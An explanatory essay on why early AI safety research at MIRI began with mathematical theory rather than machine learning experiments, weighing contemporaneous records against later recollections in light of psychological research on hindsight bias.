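# Contemporaneous Records and Hindsight in the History of Early AI Safety Strategy

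## The dispute over why AI safety research began with theory

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, and much of it concerns systems that would match or outdo people at most mental work. One of the field's oldest organisations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. From 2013 MIRI put most of its research into mathematics, asking how an idealized agent ought to reason and make decisions. Its researchers hoped that the answers would later help engineers build safe machines. The powerful AI that has since arrived came from machine learning, in which a program acquires its abilities from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Many safety researchers now run experiments on such systems.

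Since about 2022, people who took part in early AI safety research and people who only read it have argued over why researchers sought a mathematical understanding of safe agents before, or instead of, experimenting on the AI systems they had. The argument has practical stakes. When MIRI set out to raise $6 million at the end of 2025, one commenter on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* said the institute had a poor record of prediction and that readers could reasonably have less confidence in it for that reason.

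### From the Singularity Institute to ChatGPT

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute gave its purpose on tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for advanced AI built to have good effects on humanity. In 2024, MIRI wrote that the founders at first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call alignment, the problem of getting such a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of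 people interested in risks from AI and in clear thinking generally.

The institute turned to technical research in 2013. It took its present name that January, and in April MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research to the mathematics of Friendly AI. MIRI's *2013 in Review* estimated that the year had produced roughly as much public Friendly AI research as all earlier years combined. The programme was later called agent foundations. One of its problems was logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computation to verify.

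Three years later MIRI (2016) added a second agenda, on machine learning. Three people, half of the team, would spend most of their time for at least a year studying what would follow if methods like those then in use led to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human reasoning. The older agenda had left this question open. A report in July covered eight such problems, and MIRI's *New paper* (2016) connected it with "Concrete problems in AI safety", an agenda led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain.

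MIRI described the work of this agenda as theoretical, so its choice to study machine learning was not a switch from theory to experiment. One of the eight problems concerned a classifier that has seen tanks only on cloudy days and scenes without tanks only on sunny ones. When shown a tank in sunshine, it should detect that its training data do not settle the answer, and ask a person. Before anyone deployed such a system, MIRI wanted realistic statistical bounds on how often it would err or ask.

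By then the field had better-funded participants. OpenAI launched as a nonprofit research laboratory in December 2015. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation that became the field's largest funder, began making AI safety grants the same year. In 2016, after a long review of MIRI's theoretical work, it recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI "despite our strong reservations". Its technical advisers largely agreed that the theoretical agenda was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) produced transformative AI within twenty years. In 2017 the foundation awarded OpenAI $30 million.

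In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on its large language models, which are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text. MIRI had begun a more engineering-heavy line of research in 2017, but in December 2020 its director, Nate Soares, judged that it had "largely failed". MIRI wrote in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "were more impressive than some of us expected". Once anyone could question a neural network in plain English, it was natural to ask whether safety researchers should have been studying earlier neural networks from the start.

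### Three explanations

MIRI describes starting with theory as a reasoned choice. *MIRI's Approach* argues that testing a smarter-than-human system is "essential, but not sufficient", because a powerful search for solutions may find a bad one that nobody anticipated. It concludes that the system's builders also need to understand why the search should produce only satisfactory solutions. The agenda that a forum user excerpted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* also rests on the belief that researchers could already do theoretical work that would make later systems easier to align.

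A second explanation is that researchers had less choice. In the 2000s, no AI system reasoned or pursued goals generally enough for experiments on it to teach much about the dangers that worried people, so researchers used the tools they had. According to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, the shift in safety work towards decision theory and Bayesian reasoning during that decade also mirrored a wider trend in AI research.

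The unflattering explanation is that researchers misjudged machine learning, in that they thought neural networks were unlikely to lead to AGI and neglected the systems that turned out to matter. In a review for *Asterisk* that a commenter quoted under *MIRI’s 2025 fundraiser*, Clara Collier wrote that Yudkowsky was highly skeptical of neural networks for years and that the core of MIRI's case did not change when the technology did. Collier added that mainstream AI researchers had shared his doubts and that Yudkowsky has since admitted the mistake.

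These explanations could all be partly true. Someone in 2008 might have thought neural networks were unpromising, seen nothing else worth testing, and believed that tests alone would never be enough. Much of the disagreement is about how much each consideration mattered.

### Records and recollections

The evidence takes two forms. A contemporaneous record is a document made at the time of the events it describes, before anyone knew their outcome. A retrospective account is a later description, by a participant or an observer, of what people believed, intended or did. The same document can contain both, as MIRI's strategy post of April 2013 does with its plans for that year and its recollection of earlier outreach.

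Contemporaneous records and later recollections can conflict without anyone lying, as in the comments under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*. One commenter, Yarrow, wrote that as late as 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky was still claiming that symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit symbols according to rules, was more likely than deep learning to lead to AGI. Another commenter replied that this looked made up, and quoted a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky had denied that old-style symbolic systems would ever become generally intelligent, even on a computer "the size of the moon". Yarrow maintained that the claim came from a discussion in a Facebook group, where Yudkowsky had specifically said that deep learning was not "the royal road to AGI". Someone else asked whether Yarrow could find the post.

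After checking, Yarrow added a correction above the original comments on 18 January 2026, acknowledging having "misremembered some important details" of exchanges with Yudkowsky and a colleague at MIRI. Yarrow now dated the exchanges to around 2016–2018 and asked readers to treat the earlier version as "unreliable memory".

Nothing in this suggests bad faith. Yarrow could give a place, an approximate date and a turn of phrase, which is more than most people can offer about a ten-year-old online conversation, and volunteered the correction. The old Facebook comments were needed to settle the matter because, as Yarrow pointed out at the time, Yudkowsky might have changed his mind in the years after the 2008 post. The correction removes one piece of testimony that Yudkowsky did not expect much of deep learning in those years, but it does not show that he did.

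### Six kinds of disputed claim

In the same thread Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI and disclaimed any authority to speak for Yudkowsky, gave Yarrow a different answer. Sabien understood Yudkowsky to have been fairly agnostic all along about how AGI would come, and to have made some wrong guesses, but held that symbolic AI versus deep learning "was never a crux", meaning that MIRI's argument did not depend on it. This reply addresses both what Yudkowsky expected, which was Yarrow's subject, and what his reasons were. Yudkowsky could have badly underrated neural networks and still have had reasons for theory that did not depend on that error, so evidence of the error does not refute Sabien's claim about the reasons. It helps to distinguish six kinds of claim, because people in this dispute easily confuse them.

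The best evidence of what people planned is a document written to direct work or commit an organisation, such as a strategy post or mission statement, but even then one has to ask which level of the plan is at issue. In Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky described a mission, which was to "just go do it" because civilization was not handling AI friendliness on its own. He then described a strategy of gathering people who could map the theoretical problems along the way, and tactics such as research workshops. His next action was to describe a set of open problems quickly, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook. At the lower levels, MIRI plainly planned to do mathematics, but this settles little about whether its top-level plan was to build the finished AI itself.

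The reasons people gave are a separate matter, since someone can follow one plan for several reasons and publish only some of them. A published reason is good evidence that its author thought it worth publishing, but weaker evidence that it motivated anyone. In an April 2013 post, MIRI wrote that good strategic and philosophical research was hard to buy, that it had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI research, and that mathematicians would take up a crisply stated problem whether or not they cared about its social importance. (Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft result within hours.) MIRI weighed mathematics against outreach, expository writing, strategic research and philosophy, but not against experiments on machine learning systems. It therefore explained why it chose mathematics over philosophy, for example, but not why it did not choose experiments. Any of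 the three explanations could account for that omission.

What researchers expected of neural networks is harder to establish, because expectations are private and come in degrees. The best evidence would be a dated forecast with a probability, but MIRI's 2016 documents are vaguer than that. In May, MIRI called its general agenda "agnostic" about whether advanced AI would resemble present-day machine learning, and said progress in deep learning suggested that "relatively simple neural-network-inspired approaches can be very powerful and general". In August, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) listed among its assumptions that future systems "might" be substantially similar to those of the day and that AGI "might" come soon. Someone who gave these possibilities a 10% chance could have written that, as could someone who gave them 60%. The passages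 count against any claim that MIRI ignored deep learning in 2016, but they have almost no bearing on what researchers expected in 2008.

Some disputes are about what a writer meant by words that everyone agrees were written. Yudkowsky's remark about a computer the size of the moon was about "GOFAI", short for "good old-fashioned AI". Yarrow wondered whether Yudkowsky had distinguished GOFAI from symbolic AI in general, since some people do and others use the terms interchangeably. Settling such a dispute requires the surrounding passage, other uses of the term from the same years, and replies from people who read the sentence when it was new. The author's later explanation is also relevant, but it is a retrospective account like any other. A much larger dispute of this kind concerns what early writers meant when they called human values hard to specify.

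Questions about where effort and money went should depend least on memory, since anyone with the documents can count staff, dollars and papers, but summaries are still sometimes inaccurate. In its 2025 appeal, MIRI wrote that its "main focus from 2000 to ~2022 was on technical research". But in 2013 MIRI had called public outreach a major focus of its past efforts, and in 2024 it gave community-building as its primary focus for 2006–2012. Open Philanthropy also understood the institute to have spent several years mainly on articulating and communicating the problem. There is no need to suspect deceit, since a donation appeal that covers 22 years in a sentence will leave something out. The plan that MIRI (2016) published that August is more detailed. It assigned five named researchers to the machine learning agenda and at least six to the theoretical one, though it shows how MIRI meant to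 use people's time, not necessarily how they spent it.

Other claims in the dispute are counterfactual, such as whether the field would be further along if it had begun with experiments or if funders had backed theory more generously. Documents can't show what would have happened, but they can establish where events would have begun to differ. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered and rejected a grant to MIRI of about $1.5 million a year for two years, which it estimated would have allowed MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Judging what those researchers would have found, and whether any of it would have applied to language models, requires causal argument and comparison with similar work elsewhere. Richard Ngo's 2026 history of the field relies on several such judgments, as do some of the replies to it.

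## How knowing the outcome changes memory and judgment

Anyone who now describes what they expected of neural networks in 2008 or 2015 knows what neural networks went on to do. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how such knowledge affects people, and they call the main effect hindsight bias. Once people know an outcome, they tend to think that it was more foreseeable than it was, or that they foresaw it better than they did. They can do this in good faith. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 scholarly papers that discussed it.

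People can learn from an outcome without bias. Roese and Vohs explain that the problem arises when people use their new knowledge to judge what someone could have known earlier. A funder who puts more money into experiments in 2026 because deep learning succeeded is learning from experience. If the same funder concludes that MIRI should have predicted this success in 2008, that conclusion needs support from evidence people had at the time.

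### Fischhoff's students and Nixon's trips

The best-known experiments are in the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on an event they probably didn't know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The questionnaire listed four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group learned nothing about how the war ended. Each of the other four read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the real one, so three groups got a false ending. Everyone then used the passage to estimate how probable each outcome had been.

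Students who read no ending to the Gurkha war put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while students who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. For a Gurkha victory, the average estimate rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using the Gurkha war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In every one, students who believed an outcome had happened rated it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Measured in odds, the effect was strongest for outcomes that had looked unlikely beforehand. It may therefore be strong in histories of deep learning, whose success surprised many people.

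Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In a Hebrew-language run of the experiment, students who had read of a British victory rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 for those who had read of a Gurkha victory and 4.28 for those given no ending. Someone choosing which lines of a 2008 blog post to quote makes the same kind of judgment, and a remark about neural networks that readers took for an aside in 2008 can look like the main point now.

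Asking people to set the outcome aside hardly helped. Fischhoff told 80 more students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and they still rated the outcome they had been given as 9.2 points more likely than students who knew no ending did. Another 94 students had to guess the answers of students elsewhere who did not know the ending. Knowing an ending raised their guesses by 8.7 points. People who judge early AI safety research without having taken part in it face much the same task, because they have to imagine the views of someone who did not know what would happen.

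None of these students had a forecast of their own to remember. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974), a technical report that became a journal article in 1975, describes an experiment with students who did. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the students gave probabilities for fifteen possible results of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Nobody told them they would have to recall their answers. Between two weeks and several months later, just under 120 of them tried to give the same probabilities again. Those who had forgotten gave the probability they thought they would have chosen on the eve of the trip. They then marked which events they believed had happened.

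For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students generally recalled higher probabilities than they had given. For events they believed had not happened, 57% generally recalled lower ones, which is only slightly above chance. The bias for events that had happened seemed to grow with time. After two weeks 67% of the students showed it, and after several months 84% did, though this difference was on the edge of statistical significance.

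The original forecasts were fairly accurate except for unlikely events. Students believed that 10% of the events they had given no chance had occurred. Yet they remembered almost no such surprises, and very few of the events they recalled rating below 30% had happened. So a researcher's memory of having been unsurprised by deep learning is weak evidence that the researcher expected it.

Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no forecasts to say, after the fact, what they would have predicted. These students' answers showed roughly the same bias. So making an explicit forecast did little to protect people's memory of what they had thought, and they would have had to look up the forecast to be sure.

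### How large the effect is, and how reliable

Two meta-analyses found a modest average effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more likely. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two results are close. If judgments follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who know an outcome rate it as more likely than the average person who doesn't. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories.

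Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had conflicting results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment in which students had to ignore the outcome. With 890 participants, they found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, larger than the average in the meta-analyses. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, publicly registered their plan and then repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians. They found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and those who did not, and combining all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists another failed replication, by Pinto in 2024. The title of Pinto's study describes the same addition to the experiment as Seda's, a test for depressive symptoms,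 so it may not be independent evidence.

Together, the studies give good reason to expect hindsight bias across a large group of people who know the outcome, but much less reason to assume it in any one person.

### Misremembering, inevitability and foreseeability

Hindsight bias covers three beliefs, which Roese and Vohs label "I said it would happen", "It had to happen" and "I knew it would happen". People can hold these beliefs separately, and they call for different evidence.

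When someone claims "I said it would happen," only a record from the time can show that they are wrong. One explanation for such errors is that people who can't retrieve an old judgment rebuild it, starting from what they know now and adjusting backwards, usually too little. *Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?* describes another possibility, that the outcome disturbs the original memory or makes it harder to retrieve. Roese and Vohs give more weight to knowledge updating, in which a new fact strengthens the memories that fit it and leaves the others inactive. Someone who has seen deep learning succeed may easily recall being impressed by an image classifier in 2012, but not recall saying the same week that such systems would soon hit a limit.

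This may be a side effect of useful learning. In experiments that Groß and colleagues published in 2023, people's memories of their old estimates shifted even when they had learned only about other objects of the same kind, and their estimates for new objects improved. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* set out to repeat these experiments.

People can correctly remember changing their minds but misremember when they did. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Fessel, Epstude and Roese in which participants repeatedly estimated the likelihood of an outcome while they watched or read about the events leading up to it. Afterwards they reproduced the pattern of their growing confidence well, but placed it too early. The whole sequence lasted less than a minute, so the experiment doesn't show how large the error would be over years. Still, it is a reason to check the date in a statement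 like "by 2014 I was taking deep learning seriously", even when the change of mind itself is not in doubt.

The leading explanation for why people come to see an outcome as inevitable is that they look for a causal story. The better the story, the more inevitable the outcome seems. The effect can be especially strong for a surprising outcome if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. One such explanation for the success of deep learning is that more data and computing power kept producing better models. If progress in neural networks had stalled in 2014, people would have a tidy explanation for that too. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that people looking ahead can see how many causes might lead to many outcomes, but that when they look back they focus on the one outcome that occurred and simplify its causes.

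"I knew it would happen" is a belief about one's own foresight. Roese and Vohs attribute much of this effect to people finding an outcome easy to explain and mistaking that ease for certainty. In several experiments, participants who had to think of two reasons for an outcome showed more hindsight bias than those who had to think of ten, because the difficulty of finding ten made the outcome seem less predictable. Wanting to look competent may also contribute, though the evidence for such motives is weaker.

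The three beliefs can move in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of what they had expected shifted towards the outcome they were shown, but they rated that outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before learning it. So a researcher who sincerely says that nobody could have predicted ChatGPT may still misremember their own forecast.

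### The shift index

When someone's original judgment and later recollection are both numbers, researchers can measure how far the memory has moved towards the outcome:

$$\text{shift index} = \frac{\text{recalled judgment} - \text{original judgment}}{\text{outcome} - \text{original judgment}}$$

An index of 0 means the person remembers their forecast correctly, and an index of 1 means they recall the outcome as their own forecast. A negative index means the memory has moved away from the outcome. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* gives the example of a person who guesses that humans use 30 muscles for talking and then learns that the answer is 72. If this person later recalls guessing 51, the memory has moved halfway to the correct answer and the index is 0.5. Partial shifts like this are common. Older adults in Bernstein et al. (2011) tended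 to forget their original answer and recall one that was closer to the correct answer but did not match it.

Suppose that in 2015 a researcher gave a 10% chance that deep learning would underlie the most capable AI systems ten years later. It did, so the outcome counts as 100%. If the researcher now recalls having said 28%, the index is (28 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 0.2, which means the memory has moved a fifth of the way from the forecast to the outcome. Someone who said 60% and recalls 68% has the same index, although their memory moved 8 points instead of 18.

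The index exaggerates small errors when the original forecast was nearly right. A person who said 95% and recalls 99% scores 0.8 for an error of four percentage points. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* avoids this by using the simple difference between recalled and original confidence, counted as positive when the recalled confidence has shifted in the direction of the feedback.

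A more serious problem is that a single index can't separate hindsight bias from ordinary forgetting. Someone who said 10% can err upwards by 90 points but downwards by only 10, so even random errors will tend to look like bias. The Nixon study offers a way to separate the two, because Fischhoff and Beyth fitted one line to the recollections for events that students believed had happened and another for events that they believed had not. On these lines, a forecast of 10% was remembered as about 58% if the student thought the event had happened, and as about 13% if not. The first figure alone would give an index of 0.53, but some points on the lines rest on five or fewer judgments, so the exact values are not very reliable. The gap between 58% and 13% is better evidence of hindsight bias, because forgetting alone would affect both kinds of event.

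Few people in the AI safety dispute recorded the numerical estimates needed to measure how knowing the outcome changed their judgment. In 2016, for example, MIRI's researchers wrote that future systems "might" resemble those of the day, which is too imprecise to compare with a percentage.

### What reduces the bias

Telling people about hindsight bias does not seem to reduce it. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concluded that warnings have "no discernible effect". AI safety researchers have known about the bias for a long time, but familiarity with the literature does not make anyone's recollection of 2008 more reliable. An early post called *Hindsight bias* on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, describes the Gurkha experiment in some detail, though it credits the experiment to the wrong paper, the one on Nixon's trips. General training in judging one's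 own performance may not help either. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 participants remembered their earlier confidence as closer to their actual results than it had been, and the training made no significant difference.

Roese and Vohs recommend a technique called "consider the opposite", in which people explain how things could have turned out differently. In one study, doctors who had to give a reason for each of several competing diagnoses showed less hindsight bias about the correct one than doctors who did not, though some bias remained. Before judging MIRI's choice of theory in 2013, a reader could similarly write down how neural networks might have stalled. Two or three alternatives are enough, because people who struggle to think of more may decide that the actual outcome was inevitable.

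Researchers disagree somewhat about how well such techniques work. Roese and Vohs call "consider the opposite" consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not report smaller effects than studies that did not. Their meta-analysis pooled many methods, so the effect of one good method could be hidden by several useless ones. The result is still a reason not to expect much from a mental exercise.

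The wording of the question also matters. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, asked the same people for several estimates and changed the instructions between them. Estimates fell when people were asked to judge in foresight after judging in hindsight, even though they already knew the outcome. Some of what looks like distorted memory may therefore come from how people interpret the question. An interviewer who asks "How promising were neural networks in 2010?" invites an answer based on what has happened since. It is better to ask what the person would have bet on in 2010 and what they had read by then.

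The most direct remedy is to reread what one wrote instead of relying on memory. Merely having written it may do little. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports a 2026 study in which Hartmut Blank and colleagues questioned 351 scientists who were presenting posters at conferences. Some had preregistered their research, meaning that they had recorded their questions and planned analysis before seeing the results. Preregistering was unrelated to how expected the results seemed to them afterwards (a correlation of −0.01). The study did not compare the scientists' memories with their original predictions, so it can't show whether they remembered wrongly. Blank and colleagues suspect that psychologists have overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

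### From students to veterans of a research field

Recalling the strategy of a research field is different in many ways from a student recalling a forecast about Nixon. The student gave a number, the events were over within months, and little depended on the answer. Early AI safety researchers mostly expressed their views in words rather than numbers, and they now look back over ten or twenty years at choices that shaped their careers.

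Some of these differences probably make the bias worse. Roese and Vohs cite several studies in which it grew with time, as details faded and people relied on a summary of what had happened. They also argue that expertise protects against it only in fields with frequent and clear feedback, such as chess or weather forecasting. Strategists who predict the path to human-level AI get almost no such feedback for years.

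Researchers may also show less hindsight bias than study participants because people remember a judgment better if they thought hard about it at the time, and a researcher who spent months on a strategy has more to remember than a student who filled in a questionnaire. The evidence on expertise is mixed. The 1991 meta-analysis linked it to less bias, but the 2004 one, which according to Roese and Vohs defined expertise more strictly, found no relation. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence thought the Nixon result applied to its own experts, since analysts rarely appear, "or allow themselves to appear", very surprised by events. This is an informed impression from people who work with forecasters, but nobody in this case compared the analysts' memories with their files.

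The experiments also mostly measure how probable something seemed, whereas much of the dispute is about why MIRI chose theory. The closest laboratory result is the change in which facts Fischhoff's students considered relevant. It suggests that a researcher who now knows deep learning became dominant could give too much weight to whatever they once thought about it, but it doesn't establish that they would misremember their motives.

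Hindsight bias can either help or harm the reputation of MIRI's early staff. It would lead the staff to recall having taken neural networks more seriously than they did, and it would lead their critics to think that the success of neural networks was obvious at the time. The laboratory work therefore justifies checking both kinds of claim against documents, but not discounting anyone's testimony by a fixed amount.

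Written histories need the same check, because their authors also know the outcome. In 2018 Aileen Oeberst and colleagues compared versions of Wikipedia articles from before and after the events they covered. Most of the later versions showed no hindsight bias, but articles about disasters did. *I knew it all along*, a doctoral dissertation, reports experiments that suggest how this happens. Authors with more hindsight bias wrote more distorted articles, and reading such an article could increase the reader's own bias. A newcomer who learns about early AI safety from a retrospective essay may therefore pick up the author's hindsight bias.

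### Two researchers who checked themselves

In *What just happened?*, part of his 2026 history of the field, Richard Ngo criticises alignment researchers for having been so reluctant to criticise AI companies. While writing it, he reread a post by Adam Shimi, one of the few discussions of this subject before ChatGPT, and was "viscerally horrified" to find that he had given it a strong downvote, which counts for more than an ordinary one. The vote is a contemporaneous record that Ngo once opposed the kind of post he now wishes there had been more of, but it does not show why he opposed it. Ngo's explanation, which he introduces with "I think", is that he feared the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. He is recalling his motive from memory, and the forum has no record to check it against.

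Paul Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI, and his essays helped establish prosaic alignment, the attempt to make AI safe assuming that it will be built with known machine learning methods. In 2023, replying to a critic of alignment researchers' past predictions, he summarised his views from 2014 to 2020. He expected his own reading to be biased, so he urged readers to check the summary against his old posts. He also went back to a set of forecasts he had made and shared in autumn 2018.

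Christiano recalled that in 2018 and 2019 he mainly expected advanced AI to resemble AlphaZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that learned by trial and error, with most of the computing power going into that kind of training. He acknowledged that this expectation was wrong. His old forecasts show that he also allowed for something closer to what happened. He gave a 7.5% chance that by 2028 training on short tasks, with human feedback or other easily obtained signals, would produce AI capable of transforming society. He gave another 7.5% chance that such training would produce capable enough models by then, but that putting them to use would take several more years of engineering.

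These numbers are much better evidence than a memory of having kept an open mind, but they can't support everything Christiano said. He thought he had probably rated this possibility higher than almost anyone else in machine learning, but checking that would require other people's forecasts. He also said that by 2017 he had expected human feedback to work well for training language models, and that this was visible in discussions inside OpenAI but not clearly in his public writing, so outsiders can't check it. No one can calculate his shift index, because he did not say what probabilities he remembered before he looked. Other researchers who have old forecasts could still calculate theirs if they write down the probabilities they remember before looking.

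## What the surviving documents are and what they leave out

Few others in the dispute kept forecasts like Christiano's, so anyone testing a claim about early AI safety mostly has to rely on documents written for other purposes, such as recruiting a colleague or persuading a donor. These purposes affected what the writers included and omitted.

### Mailing lists and forum posts

The earliest records are messages to mailing lists. Yudkowsky's Singularitarian list began in March 1999, and SL4, a list about superintelligent AI and related subjects, followed in February 2000. Subscribers already took these subjects seriously, so Yudkowsky could be frank with them about what he needed. In April 2003, according to Timelines, he told SL4 that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book on rationality.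 A message like this is good evidence of what its author wanted at the time. Timelines adds that the book "presumably became the Sequences", the long series of blog posts that Yudkowsky completed in 2009, but this is a guess by a later editor who knew what he went on to write.

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky posted "The Plan to Singularity" to three mailing lists. He founded the institute now called MIRI with the Atkinses that July, and by 1 September he had marked large parts of the plan obsolete, partly because the institute now existed and partly because his ideas about AI had changed. The first version was one person's plan, written before MIRI existed, so it is a mistake to quote it as MIRI's strategy.

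### Research agendas and papers

In 2014 MIRI wrote its first research agenda, a list of problems it thought worth solving, partly to interest outside researchers. The agenda is the best evidence of what MIRI publicly proposed to study, but poor evidence of how staff spent their time. When MIRI (2016) took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum that October, Soares said the team was splitting its research time between the 2014 agenda and the new one on machine learning, but did not say in what proportion. Rob Bensinger, who handled much of MIRI's communication, estimated by "eyeballing it" that staff spent about six hours on research for each hour of outreach.

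MIRI did have better figures. Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, said staff roughly tracked how long they worked and on what, and typically worked 40 to 50 hours a week. But he put little weight on these numbers, especially for researchers, who would not log an idea they had in the shower. Scott Garrabrant, for example, came up with logical induction, an advance on the problem of logical uncertainty, while walking to work. Even with the logs, a historian would learn more about how staff divided their work than about where the important thinking happened.

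Papers are good evidence of what researchers proved, but much weaker evidence of why they wanted to prove it. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) apologised that his papers for academic publication did "a pretty bad job" of explaining what had confused him beforehand. He also reported repeatedly meeting people who had tried to infer MIRI's motives from some of its papers and got those motives badly wrong. Soares was defending a decision to publish less, which gave him a reason to say that publishing had achieved little. Still, his warning is sensible for anyone trying to work out from MIRI's theorems why it chose theoretical research.

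The person named at the top of a MIRI blog post may not have written all of it. In a footnote to one post, Soares said that he endorsed it and had written "a decent number of the words", but that other staff had written the rest, and that bylines on the blog had worked roughly this way for some time. A striking phrase in such a post is therefore good evidence of what MIRI was prepared to say in public, but it may not be the named author's own.

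Some planning documents contain predictions. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Garrabrant took over from Soares in forecasting how much progress the institute would make that year in each of its research areas. Readers can compare forecasts like these with results, so they are unusually good evidence of how optimistic MIRI was about its own work. The forecasts don't cover what MIRI's staff expected of neural networks.

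### Annual reviews and fundraising posts

Directors write annual reviews and fundraising posts mainly for current and potential donors. These documents are useful for dates, budgets, staff numbers, and goals that a later post will have to mention again. In its 2017 fundraiser, MIRI aimed to hire ten more research staff over 2018 and 2019. A year later, MIRI (2018) reported that it had gained two. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), published at the end of May 2019, put the number at three and the most likely total by the end of 2019 at six to eight. The review nevertheless called 2018 "a great year for MIRI". Each post is cheerful on its own, but together they show that hiring was slower than planned.

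Optimism about the research itself is harder to correct for. Soares wrote in the 2018 update that nobody working on MIRI's new research directions expected them "to die soon". Two years later he judged that the directions had largely failed. He may well have been sincere in 2018, but the post also invited engineers to apply for jobs, and MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018), which publicised it, opened the year's fundraiser. Staff might have left doubts they discussed in the office out of a post with those purposes.

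Donors also like to hear that a change of direction was planned. In its fundraising post, MIRI (2017) said it had been interested in its new research since 2015, when it had talked of running several research programmes once it could support a larger team. In another footnote to the 2018 update, Soares wrote that at least one of the new directions drew heavily on ideas he had been considering in 2015, but that the work as a whole was closer to agent foundations than many of those ideas had been. Someone who read only the fundraising post might conclude that MIRI had carried out its 2015 plan.

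Requests for money can still contain unflattering facts, which an organisation has little reason to invent while asking for donations. In October 2016, MIRI held a question session during a fundraiser, and someone asked how a person with only college-level mathematics could evaluate its work. Bensinger listed evidence that included the opinion of Open Philanthropy's advisers that three of MIRI's main topics were unlikely to matter for safety. He added that the foundation's reviewers had been unimpressed by the early results that led to logical induction, and that no leading decision theorist had given MIRI's decision theory work a significant public endorsement.

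### Grant writeups, recorded conversations and outside surveys

A funder's staff write up a grant to explain it to the public, knowing that the grantee will read it too. The writeup reliably gives the amount and the date, and it commits the funder to some reasons, though these may be incomplete. At the same question session, someone asked for MIRI's main disagreements with Open Philanthropy's technical advisers about agent foundations. Soares replied that the two sides disagreed even about what the main disagreements were. He said that many came down to mathematical intuitions he found hard to state precisely, and that different advisers had different objections. He thought it might be a while before anyone published the details, because both organisations were short of time.

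This is only the grantee's side, and Soares said that his earlier attempts to explain the disagreement were his own, not an agreed summary. If he was right, though, a writeup on behalf of "Open Philanthropy" combines the views of people who objected to MIRI for different reasons, and it can't fully explain the judgment because the people who wrote it could not put that judgment into words.

Recorded conversations are less polished, and an outsider chooses the questions. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, spoke to the institute's staff in February 2011 and posted the conversation to GiveWell's mailing list in April. It revealed a "Persistent Problems Group", meant to assemble experts to make sense of research on poorly understood topics such as diet and nutrition, which the mission statement gave no hint of. Karnofsky's correspondence that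 summer with Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's donors, was posted in July. Like the notes on the October 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, these records exist because a potential funder wanted them, so they mostly cover what a funder would ask about.

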